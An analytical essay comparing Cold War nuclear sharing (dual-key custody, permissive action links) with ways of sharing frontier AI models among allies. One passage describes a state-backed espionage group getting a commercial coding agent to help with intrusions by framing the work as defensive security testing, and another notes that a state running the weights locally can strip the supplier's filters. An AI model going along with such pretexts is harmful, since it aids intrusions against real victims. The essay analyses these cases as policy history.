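# Sharing advanced AI with military allies: custody, locks and consultation, and what nuclear sharing teaches

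## Sharing a dangerous capability with allies: the basic terms and questions

Nuclear sharing is an arrangement in which a nuclear state keeps weapons on an ally's territory and trains the ally's forces to deliver them. The United States has done this with members of NATO, the Western military alliance, since the 1950s, and still keeps bombs at air bases in several European countries. It and its allies have tried several ways to let allies rely on a very dangerous capability without giving it away. Governments now face a version of the same problem with frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, which a handful of American and Chinese companies make. The problem matters now because in June 2026 the US government cut foreign users off from two American models. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first use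 of what some had called a "kill switch".

### Extended deterrence, and why allies doubt it

Extended deterrence is a promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary, in order to deter attacks on it. In *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, Rühle (2026) counts more than 30 countries that rely on the American promise. Rühle, who spent three decades on NATO's international staff, says the promise has three purposes: it shows allies that the United States is committed to them, it warns opponents that attacking an ally might bring a major American response, and it relieves the pressure on allies to build their own nuclear arsenals.

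But the promise requires a government to risk its own cities for another country's. Van Hooft (2026) explains in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* that a war would be existential for the protected state, and probably for the aggressor, but not for the guarantor, which is an ocean away and can stay out. Europeans worried about this from early on, and they worried more after 1957, when the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, showed that Soviet rockets could threaten the American homeland.

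According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961), Charles de Gaulle, the French president, told John F. Kennedy in Paris that he thought the United States would use nuclear weapons only if it felt its own territory was directly threatened. He said the same would be true of France once it had the bomb. Kennedy asked how France would then convince the Germans that it would use its weapons for them. De Gaulle answered that the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic. France is closer to Germany than the United States is, but the decision to use French weapons would still be made in Paris.

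Rühle thinks Washington promised its allies only that it would not rule out a nuclear response. Asking whether a president would trade New York for London is therefore the wrong question, in his view, because the answer is always no and Washington never promised otherwise. This seems right as an account of how the promise deters an enemy, who has to take even a modest chance of annihilation seriously. The promise reassures an ally less, because a modest chance of rescue is a weak basis for national defence, and Rühle accepts that the final decision rests with the president of the country that owns the weapons. Allies have therefore sought more than a verbal promise, such as weapons on their own soil and some part in their use.

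### What the owner wants and what the ally wants

Even a state with no allies faces a dilemma in controlling its nuclear weapons: they should always launch on a legitimate order and never without one. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. War on the Rocks, an American defence outlet, points out that the two aims are in tension, because deterrence is supposed to depend on certain retaliation even after a surprise attack. A check that stops a rogue officer can also delay a loyal one. But Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, argues that states endanger stability when they loosen the checks by letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis.

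Within one state, a single government weighs both sides of the dilemma. In an alliance, the owner wants no use without its consent, while the ally wants the capability to be there when it needs it. Even between friends, this can cause serious disagreement, as in the Paris conversation, where de Gaulle saw abandonment in a policy that Kennedy considered prudent. De Gaulle had heard that Washington meant to raise the threshold for nuclear use, and he took this to mean that in some cases the weapons would stay in their bunkers. Kennedy replied that he only wanted better control over widely dispersed weapons, since some American companies and battalions had nuclear capabilities and a local clash over Berlin might lead to their use.

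According to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, the Italian government wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory, while American officials wanted locks to prevent "an ally seizing a weapon". The Italian phrase could cover two wishes. A host may want to be sure of having the weapon in a war, and it may also want to be sure that no foreigner starts a nuclear war from its soil without asking.

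The Cold War produced three instruments for reconciling these demands. Custody means physically holding and guarding a capability, which is distinct from the right to decide on its use. The lock, or permissive action link (PAL), is a device built into a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. Feaver (2017) describes a stolen weapon with this lock as inert. Consultation is an agreed duty to hear allies before making a decision, but it does not give them a veto.

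### What there is to share in a frontier model

Unlike a warhead, which is an object with a serial number, a frontier model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes a model as a network of simple processing nodes joined by connections, each with its own strength. These strengths are the weights. During training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples, and whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model.

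Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes only a tiny fraction of that computing power for each answer. The total is still substantial when a whole defence ministry uses the model, and the newer "reasoning" models use more computing power per answer.

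All this expense produces something small enough to carry. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized disk. An ally that has the weights still needs chips to run the model, and chips are bulkier and far easier to count. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about ninety per cent.

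An AI model runs with ordinary software around it. Some of this software restrains the model, such as filters that block harmful requests. Other software, called scaffolding, lets the model plan, use tools and act on other computers. This software matters as well as the model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an espionage operation against about thirty targets in late 2025, using a commercially available model and its own scaffolding. A state that runs the model's weights on its own machines can also leave out the supplier's filters.

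Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can also transfer part of a model's ability without its weights. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot push the frontier forward, because it needs a stronger model to learn from, but that it can speed up the spread of advanced abilities even when the developer keeps the weights secret. Nuclear sharing has no equivalent, because a pilot does not acquire any part of a bomb by training with an American one.

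### Five degrees of sharing

An owner can share a model in at least five ways. For each, an alliance needs to know who can stop the ally from using the model and who can copy it.

| Degree of sharing | What the ally gets | Who can stop use | Who can copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | Answers from a model that the owner runs | The owner | The owner alone |
| Hosted access | Its own use of a model on the supplier's computers | The supplier, and the government that regulates it | The supplier; the ally can only distil |
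| Weights in a sealed facility on allied soil | A model running in its own country behind the owner's locks | The owner, if its locks allow it; the host, by closing the building | The owner; the host too, if it breaks the seal |
| Weights handed over | The weights, to run as it likes | The ally; the owner has only indirect levers | The ally |
| Joint development | A part in building the model | Whoever the partners' agreement names | Each partner that holds the weights |

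Sharing only results is the most cautious option. For example, the owner might run its model on an ally's software and send back a list of flaws to fix. This helps the ally, but the ally has to show the owner its software first and wait until the owner has time.

Hosted access is the use of a model that runs on the supplier's computers, where the supplier can monitor its use and switch it off. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) observes that the developer keeps control over the interaction and can charge for use and add safeguards. For an ally, the drawback is the risk of losing access. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that an administrative order can withdraw a hosted model at any time, without notice and usually without any contractual remedy, and according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) the US Commerce Department still holds the power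 to withdraw access. Hosted access therefore falls well short of assured access, meaning access that the supplier cannot easily withdraw, above all in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski also borrow a distinction from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that a state at the hub of a network can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or read what passes through (the panopticon effect). The supplier of a hosted model can do both, so it can learn what worries an allied general staff from what the staff types into the model.

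A developer that can monitor the use of its model can't always prevent misuse. A Chinese espionage group used a commercial coding agent for intrusions by presenting the work to the model as defensive security testing. Anthropic, the agent's developer, detected the campaign, but by then a small number of the intrusions had succeeded.

The arrangement most like nuclear sharing is a sealed facility, where the owner's weights are kept in a guarded building in the ally's country, on hardware that can run them but doesn't let anyone extract them. A cut undersea cable would no longer end the service. Whether Washington, as the owner, could still end it remotely depends on whether the locks need a regular signal from the United States to stay open. If they do, Washington can cut off access, and the ally in effect has hosted access from a nearer site. If they don't, the ally has something close to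 assured access, and Washington must rely on the facility's security to protect the weights.

An owner that gives an ally a model's weights can no longer switch off the ally's access. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes this point about the American government's dispute with Anthropic over military use, a conflict that "does not arise when the government controls the weights", since a government can then adapt and deploy the model without the vendor. The same reasoning applies to an allied government, but it leaves out chips. An owner that controls the supply of chips, or of newer models, keeps some leverage over an ally that has the weights, but the leverage works slowly and the owner cannot get the weights back. The ally can also run as many copies of the model as its chips allow, whereas a transfer of warheads supplies a fixed number.

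Joint development need not be the most generous way to share a model with allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership of allied states and companies that would buy a computing cluster together and train a frontier model on it. The partners could then use the model either centrally, over a connection to the partnership, or through licensed bodies in each country that receive the weights over a sufficiently secure system. Under central access, a partner that helped to pay for the model can still suddenly lose access to it. Joint development does spread the knowledge needed to build the next model, because engineers who have trained a frontier model take what they learned home.

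### Proliferation and racing

Proliferation is the spread of an independent capability, meaning that a state can build or use the weapon or model without the supplier's consent. For nuclear weapons, that means having its own bomb or being able to fire another state's bomb without that state's permission. For AI, it means being able to train a frontier model, or having the weights and the chips to run them. By this definition, giving thirty allies hosted access is not proliferation, but the theft of one copy of the weights is, if the thief has the chips. Nuclear sharing is harder to classify. China and Russia object that it would create several new nuclear-armed states in wartime, when the United States releases its weapons to allied crews. Van Hooft replies that the host states have no operational control in peacetime, and that use requires permission from both the American president and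 European leaders.

A state that stops short of proliferation may still have latent capacity, meaning the people, industry and materials to build a capability quickly if its access to someone else's fails. Dependence on an ally can push states towards building their own. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China each paid for their own system. Russia and China would probably have done so anyway. Europe's Galileo is stronger evidence because it duplicated an ally's service that already worked.

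Racing means speeding up development, and accepting less safety, for fear that another party will get there first. In the nuclear case the racers wanted more warheads and better ways to deliver them. With AI it is harder to say what they are racing for. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI and found that scholars tend to speak of a "technology race" rather than an "arms race", because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, one of the studies in the review, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. If the model is right, sharing with allies could lower the risk by removing an ally's reason to race, or raise it by giving the leader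 another close competitor.

### Four tests

The same four questions apply to every arrangement, nuclear or AI, and none of them is as easy to answer as it looks.

1. Did it prevent unauthorised use? For a warhead this means firing or seizure without the owner's consent, and for a model it means forbidden uses or theft of the weights. No one has ever set off a nuclear weapon without authority, so every nuclear arrangement passes at first glance. It is more useful to ask what would have stopped someone who tried.

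2. Did the ally get access when it wanted it? No NATO ally has yet needed an American warhead in a war, so the nuclear cases offer only stand-ins, such as whether the weapons arrived and whether the ally's crews trained with them. AI gives better evidence here. A warhead can deter while it sits in a vault, but a model is useful only while it runs, and its users notice within minutes when it stops.

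3. Did the ally stop seeking its own? A government may give up a weapons programme because it feels protected, or because the programme costs too much, or because its protector threatened it. It may also stop halfway. Van Hooft describes Japan and South Korea as latent nuclear powers, and in both countries part of the elite and of the public favours going further.

4. How did rivals respond? Rivals complain about most things, and van Hooft finds the Chinese and Russian objections to nuclear sharing both partly reasonable and obviously self-serving. What a rival builds or signs is better evidence than what it says. The Soviet Union agreed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 while American nuclear weapons sat on allied bases across Western Europe.

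## Dual-key custody of nuclear weapons in Europe, 1958 to 1962

Under dual-key control, the owner and the host of a weapon must both act before anyone can use it, so each has a veto. Between 1958 and 1962 the United States applied it to missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. It also let allied aircraft stand ready with American bombs on board, watched by an American guard. The United States had legal custody of all these weapons, but a group of congressmen who inspected the arrangements in late 1960 doubted that an American on the spot could have kept an ally from using one.

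### Thor in Britain

President Eisenhower and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, agreed in principle on the Thor missile in March 1957, and the launch of Sputnik that October made the US government impatient to deploy it in Europe. At home, Macmillan faced questions from the Labour opposition about how much his government knew about American nuclear operations in Britain and what control it had over them. According to Twigge and Scott's *The Other Other Missiles of October* (2000), his negotiators wanted wording that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over missiles on American bases. A draft of January 1958 went further and set out a two-key system. Under the agreement that followed in February, the two governments would decide jointly on any launch.

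The Royal Air Force (RAF) received 60 Thor missiles, each with a 1.44-megaton warhead and a range of 1,500 miles. It based them in groups of three at four main bases (Driffield, Hemswell, Feltwell and North Luffenham) and at four satellite stations around each. RAF crews operated the missiles, and American officers had custody of the warheads. Launch orders would have come through two separate chains of command, one from the Air Ministry through RAF Bomber Command and the other from the US Strategic Air Command through its division in Britain.

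The missile lay on its side on a trailer, above ground, under a shelter that the crew could roll back, according to BCAR's *Thor Missile*. One former launch control officer described five phases, which took about 15 minutes in all:

1. The crew checked the equipment and the targeting data and began the countdown.
2. They rolled back the shelter, raised the missile upright and entered the target.
3. They loaded the fuel and checked the target data and the valves again.
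4. They switched the missile to its own power supply and topped up the liquid oxygen if necessary.
5. Authenticated launch codes arrived, the two officers turned their keys, and the engine started.

The crew could pause eight minutes from launch, with the missile upright but unfuelled, or two minutes from launch, with it fuelled. The British key set off the launch and the American key armed the warhead. Newspapers in London and Paris printed pictures of an American major with the keys hanging from his neck and of the lock they fitted, which had a switch marked "War" and "Peace". According to Time, the pictures were meant to reassure people.

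### Fitting the warheads in peacetime

The original plan kept the warheads in central storage until a crisis. An American guard and a locked bunker would have kept the RAF from a usable weapon, which is much stronger custody than a key. But readying a Thor would have taken an estimated 57 hours with the warheads at Lakenheath, an air base in Suffolk, or 24 hours with them at the main bases. With the warhead already on the missile, it took 15 minutes. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so a Thor without its warhead might well have been destroyed before it was ready to launch.

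The airmen got their way, and the warheads were fitted to the missiles. Twigge and Scott date that decision to May 1960, but an internal Pentagon account, *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), 1978), has the warheads on the missiles in 1959. Under the plans of July 1960, 40 of the 60 missiles stood at 30 minutes' readiness. Christian Herter, the US Secretary of State, had heard the objection that once the warhead was part of a missile that another nation operated, the only real American control was one of the firing keys. The objection went on that if holding one key amounted to exclusive custody, the ally holding the other key could claim exclusive custody too.

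The lock behind the American key was flawed at first. In 1960 an RAF launch control officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway. American engineers began correcting the fault on every missile, and Washington later told London that a particular combination of accidents could previously have launched many American missiles at once. Another RAF officer remembered finding ways round the dual keys as "a game we all played", apparently to expose weaknesses. Twigge and Scott believe that the problems with accidental launch had been resolved by October 1962.

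They also find the two vetoes were unequal. Only one American serviceman took part in a launch, so it is almost inconceivable that the United States could have fired a Thor against British wishes. A British crew could perhaps have overcome or tricked the lone American and armed the missile itself, though there is no sign that any crew thought of doing so.

### Jupiters and aircraft on alert

The United States placed 30 Jupiters, missiles of similar range, in Italy and 15 in Turkey, under the authority of NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who was an American general. Two keys had to go into the launch control panel, one held by the American custodian of the warhead and the other by an officer of the allied missile unit. The warheads were already on the missiles, so American custody "hung by the thin thread" of one key, as the Pentagon's *History* put it.

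The controls on aircraft were even weaker. In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander, General Lauris Norstad, decided to put the alliance's nuclear strike forces on Quick Reaction Alert, with complete American weapons already loaded on allied planes and missiles. The procedure was in force by July. An alert aircraft needed only a pilot and a runway to take off, and the pilot belonged to the host country's air force.

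The reason was the same as with Thor. Weapons at fixed, well-known sites are easy to destroy, so they are worth having only if they can leave within minutes, which they can't do from a bunker that someone else keeps locked. The ally gained most of the extra readiness, and the United States, as the owner, took on the extra risk of unauthorised use.

### Legal custody and physical custody

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbade anyone, including a foreign government, to possess an American nuclear weapon. According to the Pentagon's *History*, the word "custody" appears nowhere in the Act. It seems to have entered the discussion in December 1957, when Secretary of State John Foster Dulles offered the allies warheads "under U.S. custody". NATO's military headquarters later defined custody as enough control over access to a weapon that no one could reach it without authority except by force. The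 definition did not specify how much force, so both a heavily guarded steel vault and a single teenage guard with a rifle could meet it.

Legal custody of a weapon means owning it and being responsible for it, and physical custody means being able to keep others away from it. When the warheads were in American bunkers, the United States had both, and officials could treat legal custody as proof of physical custody. They could no longer safely do so once the warheads were on allied missiles.

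The written agreements did not explain how American control of the warheads was to work. A State Department memorandum of February 1961 quotes a typical clause, under which custody "will be the responsibility of the United States" and American personnel would be present for the purpose. The diplomats who negotiated the agreements did not know how this would work either, because the Defense Department sent them the technical arrangements only on 30 January 1961. The State Department had tried to send a man to look at the sites in the summer of 1960, but Norstad objected after the man had reached Paris. The memorandum concedes that once a warhead is on a missile, no one can judge the arrangement without seeing the equipment.

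At hearings in 1958, Pentagon witnesses assured the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for both houses of Congress, that American forces would keep the nuclear parts of weapons separate from the aircraft or missile. James Ramey, in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, argues that two keys give the United States joint custody at most. Ramey ran the committee's staff, so he was not a neutral source, but he allows that there may have been good operational reasons for the change to two keys. He objects that the executive branch made the change without telling Congress, and kept the two-key system officially secret while letting press photographers see it.

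### The Holifield inspection

In November and December 1960 a subcommittee under Chet Holifield, a Democratic congressman from California, visited 15 nuclear weapons sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went along as an adviser.

At one air base, Agnew noticed fighter-bombers with German markings and American nuclear bombs. As he remembered it in Burr (2014), *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, he asked the young American soldier on guard what he would do if the pilots came running out to take off and no one had told him it was all right. The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew advised him to disable the bombs with his gun: "shoot at those things and don't worry about it." Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos* gives another version, with such scenes in both Germany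 and Turkey, a foreign pilot already in the cockpit and an 18-year-old sentry holding a carbine.

Agnew told the story decades later, and the same blog post says the exact details are hazy. The report by Holifield's subcommittee, written within weeks of the trip, supports its substance. The subcommittee seriously doubted that the "limited possession exercised by U.S. custodial forces" over weapons on alert planes and missiles was consistent with the ban on foreign possession. It also thought the alert procedures plainly contradicted what the Pentagon had told Congress in 1958. Even the Pentagon's *History* calls the report "a cold scathing indictment" of the Defense Department.

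The subcommittee judged American custody nominal, partly on legal grounds and partly because the few Americans at the alert sites were guarding complete, loaded weapons in the hands of trained foreign crews. The report recommended better means of evacuating weapons in an emergency and a permissive action link, the coded lock that was introduced soon afterwards, on every weapon in NATO Europe. Holifield later told General Lyman Lemnitzer at a meeting of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the committee had begun to look into such a device in 1960, when it asked Agnew and another consultant, John Foster, to study the idea.

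Holifield's group wanted the executive branch to ask Congress openly to change the Act if it meant to continue alert procedures that gave allies a share in possession. The Eisenhower administration had declined to do this, arguing that a new law would limit its freedom of action, though limiting that freedom is the purpose of a custody law.

John F. Kennedy was reading the report within five weeks of taking office. According to the Office of the Chief of Naval Operations' *Debrief of President's Meeting with JCS on 23 Feb 1961* (1961), he asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether American control of nuclear weapons conformed to the law. He suggested that the Europeans might fire their nuclear weapons if they were falling back under a Soviet conventional attack, and asked, "Do we have positive control?" In May he stopped sending further weapons for allied forces until a review of NATO strategy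 was complete.

The Joint Chiefs thought nothing needed changing. John Pender, a State Department lawyer who read their paper in July 1961, felt that units in the field would use the weapons when they saw fit, without waiting for the president. OpEd News' *The U S Nuclear Presence* (2020), which reprints a commentary on the declassified papers, reports that Pender wrote that an electronic lock would not prevent an ally from seizing a weapon, but would probably remove the main motive for doing so. That autumn a military task force under General Earle Partridge made the same distinction as Holifield. It found the safeguards adequate for weapons under American control, but recommended new steps against the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces.

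### The Jupiters in Turkey, October 1962

When Kennedy learned in October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba, he said it was as if the United States had suddenly begun to put missiles in Turkey, and an adviser reminded him that it had. Twigge and Scott report that at the height of the crisis, Kennedy and other senior officials worried greatly that the Jupiter missiles in Turkey would be used without authorisation. An American attack on Cuba might have led to a Soviet attack on Turkey, and a missile crew under attack has a strong reason to fire its missiles before it loses them.

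Two keys were not enough to stop an unauthorised launch, because the safeguard still depended on a few Americans at the sites. They would have had to hold off a crew that regarded the missiles as its own defence, possibly during an air raid.

The British government had used dual keys for longer than any other ally, but it knew little about the arrangement in Turkey. On 28 October 1962, Macmillan's private secretary was still asking the White House whether Turks or Americans manned the missiles there.

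### The keys against the four tests

Two keys prevent unauthorised use only if each key-holder can stop the other, either by force or because the weapon physically cannot work without both of them. The British could certainly stop the Americans from launching a Thor, since they supplied the whole crew. The American officer depended on a lock that had once given way under someone's elbow, and on the good faith of the British crew, which probably did more than the key. But Britain was the one ally whose land bases the Joint Committee seemed to consider reliable, and supplying Turkey with the control panel could not ensure the same good faith there. For the alert aircraft, preventing unauthorised use depended on whether a sentry would have fired on an ally's plane.

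The allies got weapons that were nearly ready to fire, and could make them readier without asking. On 27 October 1962 Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, put his force on alert, and his staff telephoned orders that brought 59 of the 60 Thor missiles to 15 minutes' readiness. He apparently did not consult the Americans first. American officers at the bases must have known, but no available record shows that anyone senior in Washington did. The American key controlled only the last step of a launch. Washington was meanwhile treating the readiness of the missiles in Cuba as a sign of what Moscow intended, and Moscow could have read the Thors the same way. It is not known whether the American officers would have turned their keys when Britain wanted them to.

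Britain already had its own nuclear bombers, which Thor did not replace, and in July 1962 its ministers decided to give the missiles up. The defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, argued that Thor was expensive and was "not part of our independent contribution to the deterrent". Although the RAF operated the missiles, they did not count towards independence because they needed an American key.

The State Department formally assured the Soviet Union that the United States had "exclusive custody" of the weapons held for NATO forces, before the Pentagon had shown American diplomats how custody worked. It is hard to tell whether Moscow believed the assurance. On 27 October 1962 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, publicly demanded that the United States remove the missiles in Turkey, and Washington secretly agreed. The day before, Macmillan had offered to immobilise the Thor missiles in Britain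 to help the Russians save face, but Kennedy showed no interest. Britain had four times as many missiles as Turkey under much the same system of keys, so the keys can hardly explain why Khrushchev singled out Turkey. Turkey's position on the Soviet border is a likelier reason.

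## Permissive action links: the coded lock on the weapon

An American officer with a key could veto a launch only as long as nobody took the key from him. The permissive action link, which Holifield's subcommittee had recommended after its tour of the bases, was a coded lock inside the weapon, and the United States could keep the code in another building or another country. An ally that had the aircraft, the runway and even the bomb still could not detonate it without the code.

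### Kennedy's order of June 1962

Kennedy halted further weapons for the allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. His order of 6 June 1962, National Security Action Memorandum 160 (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962), committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces.

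He was acting on a review by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four things a lock might be for, each technically harder than the one before:

1. To stop a single deranged person from setting off a weapon.
2. To meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. To stop American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle.
4. To make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized it.

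Wiesner thought that existing safeguards already partly met the first aim. The fourth could not be met in 1962, because it required a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had yet developed one. He expected the available equipment to give "probably decisive" protection against deranged individuals and to deter troops from unauthorised use. He did not expect it to stop a government that had captured a bomb and had time to work on it.

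Wiesner offered Kennedy five programmes. The narrowest covered the Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert, and would have cost $2.9 million and taken until June 1963. The widest, which Kennedy chose, also covered the American weapons committed to NATO, including those for carrier aircraft in European waters. Wiesner estimated that it would cost $23.4 million and be completed in August 1964. He had no hardware to propose for the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield missile that troops might carry close to the front, where an enemy could most easily overrun them.

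Wiesner also pointed out that commanders could keep the codes at any level of command they chose. If circumstances demanded it, they could give them to the American custodian at the site, which would return the weapon to its 1962 level of readiness and control. This presumably made the plan easier for the generals to accept, but the lock adds little to the protection a custodian already provides if he also holds the code.

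### Who resisted the locks

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", and they put readiness first. Their chairman, General Lemnitzer, explained the worry at a secret hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in September 1962 (the transcript is in the National Security Archive). He accepted that the lock was useful where foreigners might obtain a weapon, but he feared that American troops would be in a nuclear war with weapons that would not work, because an explosion had destroyed the headquarters or cut the communications. This was a reasonable fear. Holifield recalled a base that depended on local commercial telephone lines to reach General Norstad in Paris. If the code had to come down such a line, an enemy could have disarmed the base by cutting it.

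Holifield also had doubts by then, although his committee had started the push for locks. He wanted them to protect against saboteurs, spies or a "Colonel's Revolt" in an unstable host country. He thought they would only cause delay on American ships, where no foreigner came near the weapons, and his committee worried about fitting them everywhere before anyone had experience of using them.

Officials from the White House and the State and Defense Departments had also told the committee that the United States should treat its own forces and its allies' alike. They had recently decided against giving allied alert units two-stage (thermonuclear) weapons, and the American alert units had lost theirs as a result. Holifield thought such uniformity "completely wrong", and Lemnitzer agreed that NATO had never worked that way. Still, locking only the weapons for allied forces would have shown the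 allies that Washington distrusted them, whereas a programme that locked every weapon could pass as a general safety measure.

At the hearing Holifield was still calling the device a "prescribed action link", and officials settled on "permissive" because it sounded less restrictive to the military. The armed forces came to accept the lock mainly because it let them keep control of their weapons while scattering them in a crisis, so that an enemy could not destroy or capture them all at once.

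### How the device developed

Sandia National Laboratories, the American laboratory that developed the locks, made *Always/Never*, a documentary on the safety and control of nuclear weapons in which its engineers tell part of the story. The detailed designs are secret, but the public record is good enough to follow the main steps.

The first locks were mechanical combination locks with three digits. Later versions had longer combinations, so that two people could each hold half. Some locks covered a socket, and the weapon could not arm until someone opened the lock and inserted a plug. In Wiesner's plan, crews would keep the plugs in safes that destroyed their contents if anyone forced them open. This arrangement was quick to fit and easy to understand, but much of the protection was on the outside of the weapon.

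The next step was a coded electrical switch inside the weapon. Harold Agnew, the physicist who had gone on Holifield's tour, described the principle in a memo of January 1961. A small decoder sits deep inside the weapon, connected by cable to a socket that the crew can reach. Until the right signal arrives, the decoder interrupts circuits that the weapon needs to arm. To bypass it, someone has to take the weapon apart and reassemble it. The first such switches, known as Category A, went on missiles, and crews entered a four-digit code from a portable box. Category B switches went on bombs. They let an aircrew enter the code from the cockpit, and a crew could also relock the weapon or change its code.

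Later models of Category B added a limit on wrong guesses. In the six-digit locks that followed, too many wrong codes disabled the weapon. Category D could also hold separate codes for unlocking the weapon, for training, and for disabling the weapon if an enemy was about to capture it. Category F lengthened the code to twelve digits.

| Lock | Digits in the code | Possible codes | Average search at one try a second |
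|---|---|---|---|
| Early combination lock | 3 | 1,000 | 8 minutes |
| Categories A and B | 4 | 10,000 | 83 minutes |
| Categories C and D | 6 | 1,000,000 | 5.8 days |
| Category F | 12 | 1,000,000,000,000 | nearly 16,000 years |

A six-digit code has a million possible values. If nothing limits the number of guesses, someone who tries one a second without repeating any will find the right one after 500,000 seconds on average, or a little under six days. A thief who has hidden a bomb may well have that long. But if the lock permits only ten tries, his chance of success is 1 in 100,000, however long he has. With a four-digit code and the same limit, it is 1 in 1,000.

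A Category D lock had six unlock codes, any one of which would open it, so that one message could release a chosen group of weapons. The extra codes also made the lock easier to open by guessing. With six valid codes among a million possible ones, ten guesses have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of success, and an unlimited search takes about 40 hours on average instead of six days. These odds assume that the codes were chosen at random and kept secret.

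Limiting the number of guesses does not stop a thief who bypasses the keypad and tampers with the wiring. In 1961, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory began looking for a way to make the weapon useless if anyone interfered with the lock, rather than trying to make the lock indestructible. By 1964 they had shown that this could work, and the later categories used the method. Designers put a protective skin around the lock or the whole weapon. Breaking through it would do irreparable damage, and the weapon would have to go back to the factory.

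An ordinary switch blocks a weapon that is otherwise complete, so a sufficiently clever thief needs only to bypass the switch. Designers can go further by encrypting some of the information the weapon needs to fire and making the code the decryption key, so that a thief without the code is missing part of the weapon. Donald Cotter, a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear weapons, wrote in 1987 that the newer switches and their controllers processed information using "cryptological techniques". No public source settles exactly what they encrypt, though outsiders often guess that it is the timing of the explosion.

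American weapons also have separate devices against accidents, such as a switch that opens only to one unusual pattern of signals, which a fire or a crash is very unlikely to produce. A permissive action link is meant to stop people, so its code has to be secret, unlike the switch's pattern.

### What the lock depends on

The lock has to sit inside an object that is hard to rebuild. Nuclear weapons are unusually hard to rebuild because their parts must work together very precisely and very few places in the world can make or remachine them. Someone who took a bomb apart to remove the lock would have to do the work of a weapons factory to rebuild it.

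Bypassing a lock must also ruin what it protects, or even a well-built lock will only delay a thief. In the 1980s, admirers of the later locks claimed that even someone with a set of drawings and the skills of a national weapons laboratory could not cause a detonation without the code. The tests that would support this claim are secret. A ruined bomb also still contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a state with its own weapons engineers could eventually use in a bomb it designed itself. A lock on a bomb in an allied country may only need to hold until American troops arrive.

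The owner alone must hold the codes. Ukraine came close to testing this when the Soviet Union broke up and left it with the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. The weapons were on its territory, but Russia controlled the codes and the command system. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give the weapons up, partly because lacking the codes made keeping them much less attractive. Upkeep was also expensive, and both Washington and Moscow pressed hard. Pakistan later worried about keeping sole control of weapons it owned. When American officials considered offering it lock technology, the Pakistanis feared that the Americans would build in a hidden "kill switch". American lawyers also objected, and Pakistan apparently developed its own version.

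Keeping the codes from the host is easier than deciding where to keep them. If too few headquarters hold them, the enemy may destroy all of those headquarters, as Lemnitzer feared, but giving them to too many raises the risk of misuse. The United States spread the codes fairly widely, though not down to the commanders of individual weapons. The codes that a president carries prove who is giving the order and do not unlock a weapon. Feaver stresses this difference between the message that authorises use and the message that makes it possible. The lock checks only for the unlock code, so an officer who has that code could in principle arm a weapon without the president's order.

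The lock also does little once the code has been sent out. American safeguards concentrate on the time before a president authorises nuclear use, as War on the Rocks points out, and the danger of an unauthorised launch is greater after a first limited strike. Commanders would then hold unlocked weapons and have poor communications and strong reasons to act. In Europe, those weapons could be mounted on allied aircraft.

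### Vaults under the aircraft

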